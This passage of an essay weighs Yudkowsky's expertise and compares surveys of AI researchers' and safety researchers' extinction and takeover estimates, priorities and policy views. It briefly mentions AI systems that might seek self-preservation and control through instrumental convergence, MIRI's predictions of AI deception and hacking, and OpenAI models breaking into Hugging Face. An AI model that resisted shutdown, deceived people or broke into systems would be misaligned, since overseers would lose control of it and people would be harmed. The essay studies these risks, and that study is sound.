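The complaint about Yudkowsky's credentials has merit. A degree or a journal article shows that people who know a subject have checked someone's work, and readers who can't check it themselves have good reason to care about that. A blogger can also ignore objections that a peer reviewer would require an author to answer. Practical experience matters too, because the most disputed premises in Yudkowsky's argument are about what training does to a neural network. Someone who has trained large models and watched them fail may have better instincts about this than someone who has only read about it. Yudkowsky also asks for a great deal of trust, since he wants governments to accept some risk of nuclear war because of his forecast.

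Weiss-Blatt came close to this objection when she complained that *The AI Doc* treated him as the equal of Fei-Fei Li. Other critics object more broadly. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a March 2023 comment in which Pinker wrote that discussions of AI's existential threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology" and other sources of knowledge. He thought the people involved started with a couple of assumptions and kept adding dubious ones.

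*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a polemical essay by the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), attacks the community that formed around Yudkowsky more than his schooling. Duncan accuses the community of incubating "salvation stories" and abusive experiments, and thinks this history matters "now that its alumni are asking for public trust on AI". Abusive behaviour in a community doesn't make its arguments about AI wrong, but it can matter to people who can't check those arguments and have to decide whether to trust those making them.

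### Five tests for choosing an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert first. He suggested five kinds of evidence:

1. The experts' arguments, and how well they answer each other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What qualified people think of their competence, including any degrees they have awarded them.
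4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. They can still notice when one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He is much more wary of quick, smooth replies, because anyone can learn to give them with practice. Yudkowsky had been answering objections for two decades when he appeared on the Bankless podcast, so the hosts' inability to refute him is very weak evidence of his expertise. His exchanges with researchers like Christiano are a better test, but far fewer people have followed them.

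Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand such followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, because they would have agreed with him even if he was wrong.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert would predict the disaster 60% of the time if it were coming and 30% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning therefore doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, the odds double again to 4 to 9, or about 31%. But suppose the second expert simply repeats the first one's warnings 80% of the time, whether or not they are true. The two warnings together then multiply the original odds by

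(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8) = 2

The 0.8 cancels out, so the probability stays at 18%. In general, if *H* is the hypothesis and expert X already believes it, expert Y's agreement adds support only when

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

Many people who share Yudkowsky's views learned them from his writing, so their agreement adds less support than the same number of independent opinions would. They may still have judged his arguments for themselves, and Goldman gives some weight to a person who hears an expert's reasons, looks for flaws and still agrees. Hinton and Bengio add much more support because they built their careers outside Yudkowsky's circle and could easily have dismissed the idea. However, they support a weaker claim than his. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is evidence that the danger is serious, though not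 that it is nearly certain, and it counts against anyone who claims near-certainty.

Yudkowsky lacks formal credentials, but qualified people such as Bengio have praised his book, though they often respect him without sharing his confidence. Excellent credentials don't settle who is right about the risk, since LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero.

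**Interests.** Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Yudkowsky doesn't sell AI, and MIRI lost money on the book, but his reputation and MIRI's donations depend on people taking the danger seriously. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding.

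Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many of the attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston conceded that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A person who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows the subject. Yudkowsky's record on checkable forecasts is mixed. MIRI's reported success in predicting deception and hacking supports his credibility, but his 2006 assumption about hand-built AI counts against it.

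Only the lack of formal credentials counts clearly against Yudkowsky. But none of the five tests gives a novice much reason to share his near-certainty.

### An expert in what?

A novice also has to know which subject the expert should be an expert in. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made a distinction that helps with this, between contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, such as running its experiments, and interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it.

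Collins is the standard example of an interactional expert. He spent decades studying physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he can discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't do the experiments or the mathematics.

*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a summary of Evans and Collins's categories of expertise, starts with "beer-mat knowledge", such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess. Even someone who has read the technical papers ranks below an interactional expert, because they may not know which papers the field considers important.

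Yudkowsky is at best an interactional expert in building large AI systems, meaning someone who can discuss the work competently but can't do it. He is a contributor to alignment, since he helped define the problems that researchers work on. A critic could reply that astrology also has leading contributors, and their work doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

Goldman thinks an expert must have many true beliefs about a subject and be able to answer new questions about it. By that standard, nobody can be sure whether Yudkowsky is an expert on AI catastrophe without knowing whether he is right. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for someone who knows the existing evidence and what others in the field think of it. Yudkowsky probably qualifies in that sense, and so do many people who disagree with him.

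Yudkowsky's defenders probably could not rely on Collins for support. In *Expertise revisited II*, he and his colleagues warned that outsiders should not be able to justify intervening in a technical dispute merely by invoking interactional expertise. A reviewer quoted in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* read Collins's 2014 book as denying specialist status to anyone outside the scientific community.

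### Three replies

An argument is no worse for coming from someone without a degree, so anyone who can check Yudkowsky's premises should ignore his schooling. But most people can't check them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a paper that criticises Goldman's whole approach, still agrees with him that it is "extremely unpromising" for novices to settle such disputes by assessing the issue themselves.

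The reply also works better for some of his claims than for others. Readers can compare his claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with what the companies' researchers admit. But his view that learning to do it could easily take thirty years and his 99% estimate of extinction both rest heavily on personal judgement. Readers deciding how far to trust that judgement can reasonably ask about his training and past forecasts.

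Yudkowsky's defenders can also argue that nobody has credentials in predicting what a superintelligence would do. Yampolskiy has pointed out that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch, such as computer vision, and that a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even chance. This is a good answer to people who simply defer to AI engineers, but it also undermines Yudkowsky, because he can't justify being 99% sure if expertise helps so little here.

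The third reply is that scientists with outstanding credentials later expressed similar concerns. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by a critic, describes how Hawking and Hinton came to endorse ideas that began among "academics and internet denizens". In interviews for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among those who explained why they were still worried.

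### Did the critics change their minds?

If critics had objected mainly to Yudkowsky's lack of credentials, Hinton and Bengio's warnings should have won some of them over. Nobody seems to have surveyed the critics before and after the warnings, but Pinker is a useful example because he complained about the discussions two months before the extinction statement of May 2023.

Pinker's position has barely changed. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that AI has real dangers but still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". This is consistent, because he had mainly objected to the reasoning, and a Nobel laureate can reason badly. But his remark about "real AI" no longer fits the most prominent people giving the warning, since few people know more about real AI than Hinton and Bengio.

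Other critics raise objections that better credentials would not answer. Barnett and colleagues call the argument unfalsifiable. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that Yudkowsky has never worked in the industry.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with them, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He is right that a marketing plot can't explain this.

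Coxon was an insider, but people still questioned how much he knew. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), was surprised by "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Marcus was more careful in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thought that Coxon could testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but that some of his other claims were outside his expertise. Judging each claim separately would be sensible for every spokesperson.

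### What AI experts know about AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether AI experts know much about AI safety, rather than whether safety spokespeople know much about AI. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten were safety researchers.

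According to the survey's summary, 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Russell's coffee robot is an example. The idea is central to the case that AI could be dangerous without anyone making it hostile.

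The 21% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the summary misdescribes it. According to the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 16% knew a little. Some ordinary machine learning terms were also unfamiliar to many respondents:

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
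| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (a machine learning term) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (a machine learning term) | 41% |

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, and an AI researcher could understand the danger without having heard of the idea. People can also believe in instrumental convergence without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

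The 78% agreement that researchers should worry about a catastrophe doesn't show that experts are alarmed, either. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated", so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think researchers should worry about a catastrophe and also think Yudkowsky exaggerates the risk.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it, and there is some evidence for this. Only 15% of the people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought that we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23. Even if familiarity were the cause, it would account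 for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared).

Knowing AI safety terms may not be what makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. The safety researchers also knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so even ten of them could account for part of the correlation.

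Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: an excerpt by Russell about alignment, two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but none of the readings clearly changed their views. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect. Reading for a few minutes also doesn't make someone familiar with a field.

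Nine out of ten people didn't reply to the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI safety. Even so, the results count against treating every AI researcher as an authority on catastrophe. They don't show that safety researchers are better judges by default, because the safety researchers knew somewhat less about machine learning.

### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

Pinker's critics have accused him of the same ignorance. After he debated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, a reader of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was sad that Pinker had argued about AI for years without seeming to know about instrumental convergence, the theory that a machine could seek power simply because power is useful. Pinker had mocked the idea of an intelligent tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination", but the theory doesn't require such a lust.

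On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027, challenged Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, to a public debate. Neither man is an AI researcher. Pinker declined six days later, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", so they argued in open letters instead.

Pinker mainly argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be smarter than people. He added that the AI systems that are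 best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so it makes sense to speak of general ability.

Alexander then in effect applied Goldman's track-record test. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that later models would overcome such failures, while Pinker, by Alexander's account, guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do the trophy sum. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". By the time of Alexander's letter, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

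This is strong evidence that Pinker underestimated how capable AI would become, even though his opponent chose the examples. But it is weak evidence about what a very capable AI would try to do, and Alexander's forecast of extinction also depends on that.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, tried to use a forecast against Alexander in return. He noted on 23 November that 2027 was only about six weeks away, and that *AI 2027* had given it as the most likely year. However, in the passage he quoted, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 will not show whether the scenario was right about extinction.

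Alexander also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people worried about AI were paranoid and that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy. Pinker said he had never called Alexander names, apologised for any accidental offence, and wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". Alexander then called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and admitted that he had not proposed the debate to find the truth.

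Pinker's distinction is good, but he hasn't always kept to it. In 2023 he accused the people worried about AI of sharing "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationality and effective altruism movements. This criticized a group of people as well as their ideas. Alexander's attack on Pinker's integrity was more personal and did not strengthen his better points about Pinker's forecasts.

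Alexander and Pinker may disagree less about policy than the insults suggest. In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) notes that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They remain far apart on the odds of extinction, which Alexander puts between a fifth and a third. Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points".

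Four days after his second essay, Pinker was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. The introduction to Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026) lists Pinker's Harvard chair in psychology, his membership in the National Academy of Sciences and two Pulitzer nominations, but no qualification in computing. His research on the mind is relevant to what intelligence is, but it doesn't make him an expert on how AI systems behave. If never having built an AI system is a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky, it is also a reason to give Pinker's credentials little weight on how such systems behave.

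## How far spokespeople's views differ from researchers' views

Comparing people's estimates of the probability of extinction is a reasonable way to find out whether a spokesperson is typical of the people they seem to represent, even if Pinker is right that such estimates are only moods expressed as numbers.

Spokespeople can differ from researchers about how likely a catastrophe is, which risks should come first, and what governments should do. They can agree on one of these and disagree on another. Shlegeris, for instance, thinks an AI takeover is quite likely but had a low opinion of Yudkowsky and Soares's advice on preventing one.

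The gap also depends on which researchers one asks. Safety researchers mostly chose their subject because it worried them, so they give higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers in general.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best recent figures for the safety field come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

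Yudkowsky's estimate is above this range. He told Roose that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, according to DT Next. That equals odds of 199 to 1, about 600 times the median attendee's odds of 1 to 3 (25%). The most pessimistic attendee's estimate of 95% equals odds of 19 to 1.

The gap is probably larger, because Yudkowsky was talking about death and the attendees were also counting a permanent loss of control. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Shlegeris, one of the more worried people in the field, has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive and has a 25% chance of killing everyone. Multiplying these numbers gives a person alive today a 17.5% chance of dying in a takeover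 and humanity a 9% chance of extinction, both far below 99.5%.

The 59 attendees were not a random sample of safety researchers, and some of them lead organisations rather than do research. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to attend a summit on existential security, which may be why nobody answered below 5%.

Older surveys show how much estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked and how. In 2021 Bensinger, who works at MIRI, surveyed 44 people researching the long-term effects of AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%. A separate survey of 75 researchers at around the same time covered existential catastrophes due to AI, including those caused by misuse. That is a broader question, so the answers should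 have been higher, but the median was only 10%.

Nobody has fully explained the difference. The mix of respondents may have mattered, since five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The format may also have mattered, because the other survey offered a list of mostly low probabilities to choose from, which Bensinger suspected made low answers seem more normal. His own respondents knew who was asking and may have guessed what he thought. The 2026 median of 25% falls between the two earlier results, but the three surveys had different respondents and questions, so they don't establish a trend.

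### AI researchers in general

AI researchers are less pessimistic than the spokespeople, though more worried than many people would expect. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. The group varied the wording of its extinction question between respondents to see whether it affected their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the most general version, which asked how likely extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

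The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%. A headline could truthfully use either number, but the mean would sound much more alarming.

The wording of the question affected the answers. One version asked only about catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI. It covered fewer possible catastrophes than the general question, so its median answer should have been lower, but it was higher, at 10%. The researchers evidently did not have precise probabilities in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges this in its *FAQ*, describing experts' predictions as "inconsistent and unreliable".

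When AI Impacts asked researchers about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction.

The researchers' answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that put the same question to 241 language models, still compared them with the researchers of 2023. Even the summit attendees answered before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Christiano's September warning, reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). If other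 researchers have also become more worried, all of these medians are too low.

### Not all spokespeople are at the extreme

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected the probabilities that well-known people have given. The table sets some of them beside the survey results.

| Person or group | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% |
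| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| **Median of 59 summit attendees (2026)** | **25%** |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| **Median of 1,321 AI researchers (2023)** | **5%** |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% |

These people were not all answering the same question, so small differences between their answers mean nothing. But the table makes it hard to claim that spokespeople in general exaggerate what safety researchers believe. Bengio, Hinton and Amodei all gave answers at or below the middle of the summit group's. Their answers were above the median AI researcher's, but a large minority of AI researchers gave similar ones.

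Safety researchers inside the companies have given similar figures for extinction alone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10%.

LeCun's estimate is as unusual as Yudkowsky's. The odds he gives are less than 1/500 of the median AI researcher's. A television debate between the two would therefore feature views that very few researchers share.

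### Which risks should come first?

Yudkowsky and Soares write almost entirely about a superintelligence that pursues its own goals. The summit attendees were at least as interested in what people might do with AI. The organisers asked them whether the field should put more or less effort into each kind of risk, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI scored −0.14, while the use of AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, scored +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more work on it.

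The question was about additional effort, so attendees could have thought misaligned AI was the most important problem in the world and still thought that enough people were already working on it. The slightly negative score came almost entirely from attendees who did not expect AI to be able to do most human jobs until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner tended to want more work on misaligned AI.

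The organisers asked attendees which kinds of work needed much more money and people, and each person could pick three areas. Only 15% chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices. This puts the attendees surprisingly close to Yudkowsky, who gave up technical work for public argument, though most of them presumably have less pessimistic reasons.

One reader of the results objected that the sample came from a single cluster of people, which he guessed did about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's leading members, and then presented their poll responses as the views of the field's leaders. Several of the memos argued for more work on human takeovers.

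The survey's author accepted that an event about existential risk would attract like-minded people. But he or she replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had determined which memos got the most attention. Another reader said a fair sample would need to include MIRI, campaigners for a pause, machine learning academics, Anthropic, and people who study how AI systems and institutions interact. A summit attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented.

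The objection weakens the finding on priorities more than the finding on probability. If the organisers had missed forty people who all put the risk at 70% or more, and nobody else, the median would still be below 70%. But on priorities, a score of −0.14 is so close to zero that a few more people from MIRI could have made it positive. The objection doesn't explain the strong support for work on human takeovers as easily, though the memos may have raised that support a little.

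### What AI researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported that no single worry dominated:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
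|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The order depends partly on how the team divided up the answers. The team could have put an answer about losing control of AI under existential risk, alignment and control, "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) or "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together these come to at most 12%, which is more than any single category in the table. But the categories for bad uses of AI also belong together, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned at least one of them, so loss of control still wouldn't come first if similar answers were combined.

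Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasted the 3% with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The article's headline included the answer "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also wrote that the 3% gave an incomplete picture, since a larger group had mentioned control or alignment.

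The 3% and the 5% median from AI Impacts can both be true. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity, and all are nearly certain that criminals will use it for fraud next year. Asked to name one worry, 97 choose fraud, misinformation or lost jobs, because these are already happening, and three choose extinction. The median probability of extinction is then 5%, while the share of researchers naming it as their worry is 3%.

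A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who took their own 5% literally, and worried in proportion to the expected harm, would worry far more about extinction than about fraud. Most of these researchers apparently don't worry this way, or don't put much weight on the number they gave. Field's smaller survey weakly suggests the same, since some respondents thought both that researchers should worry about catastrophes and that people overstate them.

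Some people may say 5% when they mean something much smaller. In one experiment, researchers told people about very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1-in-300,000 chance), then asked them for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own result, because someone who meant 0.0001% would have rounded it to 0% or 1%, and the many people who answered 10% or 50% can't all have meant something tiny. This seems right, but the experiment is another reason not to treat the 5% as a measurement.

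Experts rank the risks in a different order again when asked about severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in AI and its governance to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts' top five were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

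A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. A single bad hurricane can cause that much damage, so the figure can't be compared with anyone's p(doom). But the experts did rank some of the spokespeople's subjects near the top, including the race between companies that Coxon complained about. Misaligned AI appears in the top five only as one of several ways dangerous capabilities could do harm.

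These surveys indicate that Yudkowsky's priorities differ from those of AI researchers in general, who mostly think first of what people will do with AI. The difference is smaller for other spokespeople. Russell, for example, devoted one Reith Lecture to weapons and another to jobs, and his concerns are similar to those in the UCL table.

According to Tech Brew (2025), the UCL team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of researchers' views, and they counted company leaders and evangelists for the technology among those voices. In their own survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits, a view that spokespeople who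 only predict disaster or only promote the technology don't represent.

### The two teams criticise each other

O'Donovan and his colleagues think AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question. In their view, AI researchers have no special ability to predict the future, and asking them for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

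Others had made similar complaints when the results first came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics were also suspicious because funders connected to effective altruism had paid for some of AI Impacts' work.

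Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has good answers to several of these points. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people who feared extinction had no obvious reason to reply more often than others. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so sceptics did not give up when they saw the word "extinction". The most useful answer is that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced the result.

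The complaint about framing is harder for Grace to answer. The survey did cover ordinary risks. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any about extinction, and more than half of those asked thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. But everyone who answered an extinction question had to give a number, including people who had never thought about the question before. Grace replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway. She also thinks it is useful to know that AI researchers are not confident of safety, even if their forecasts are poor.

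AI Impacts has in turn criticised the UCL survey for its response rate, for doing little to check whether respondents were typical, for choosing its population in an unclear way and for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL paper published in March 2026 addresses some of these criticisms. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers in an online archive since 2020 and invited a random selection of them. It used only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

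Each side chose a response rate that suited it. UCL reported 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. AI Impacts gives UCL only 4%, which counts the answers UCL analysed, and compares this with its own 15%, which counts everyone who answered anything. The fairer comparisons are these:

| | AI Impacts (2023) | UCL (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | about 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
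| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | none |

AI Impacts did two or three times better on any of these measures, but more than four fifths of the people it invited also didn't reply. This matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and AI Impacts did more to check for that. It found, for example, that women were a third less likely than average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but there were too few women in the population for this to change the result much.

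The AI Impacts and UCL teams disagree mostly about which question is worth asking. AI Impacts has the stronger methods for finding out who holds a given opinion, while the UCL question is better for finding out what researchers are thinking about. Judging how far Yudkowsky's views differ from theirs requires both kinds of information.

### What should governments do?

There is much less evidence about policy. The summit organisers did not ask whether governments should ban superintelligence, though one attendee commented that a slowdown or pause should have been its own category and deserved "much more" effort.

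*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, argues for a halt and cites the 2023 survey as evidence of broad agreement that misaligned AI is a serious threat. The survey is fair evidence of concern, but it can't show which policies respondents favor. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may want more testing, stricter rules or a ban.

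The largest public statement by people who build these systems contains a milder request. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 AI company employees asked for government help with tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the option of buying time, but did not demand that anyone use it immediately. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

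People who want a total ban could have signed the letter as a first step, just as people with very different fears signed the extinction statement in 2023. So the letter shows what more than a thousand employees could agree on, but some of them may support more than it asks for.

In September, 22 researchers including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist published a joint paper with more specific proposals. According to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), they want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and regulators to station inspectors inside the companies. They also want a way to reduce or suspend work that does not meet safety standards. This would be a major change in how governments treat the industry, but companies that met the standards could continue, which Yudkowsky would not allow.

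AI researchers in general may also have moved towards favouring a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is striking because their careers depend on that development. But the majority includes researchers who would only slow development, whereas Yudkowsky proposes stopping it.

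Even companies have begun to act on the idea of slowing AI development. OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Wanting a slowdown was not unusual in 2023 either, when tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter. Yudkowsky stood out then because he thought the letter asked for too little. He still stands out because he wants a worldwide ban with no end date and is willing to have a data centre bombed to enforce it.

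### At the edge of the field

The gap in probability is the best supported of the three, at least for Yudkowsky. No plausible error in the surveys would make 99.5% a typical answer among safety researchers, let alone AI researchers in general. The evidence on priorities is good for AI researchers, whose greatest worries are mostly about ordinary misuse. It is weak for safety researchers, because the evidence about them comes from one question at one summit.

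Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than the typical safety researcher, but others in the field hold similar views. The five MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey put the probability of disaster at 80% on average, compared with 21% for those at OpenAI, so the view that disaster is very likely is roughly standard at one of the field's oldest organisations. Nine of the 59 people at the summit also put the probability at 70% or more, even though the organisers may have invited too few people from MIRI.

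Hinton and Bengio are much closer to the middle. Both are more worried than most AI researchers but slightly less worried than the typical summit attendee. The policies they support resemble what many company employees have asked for.

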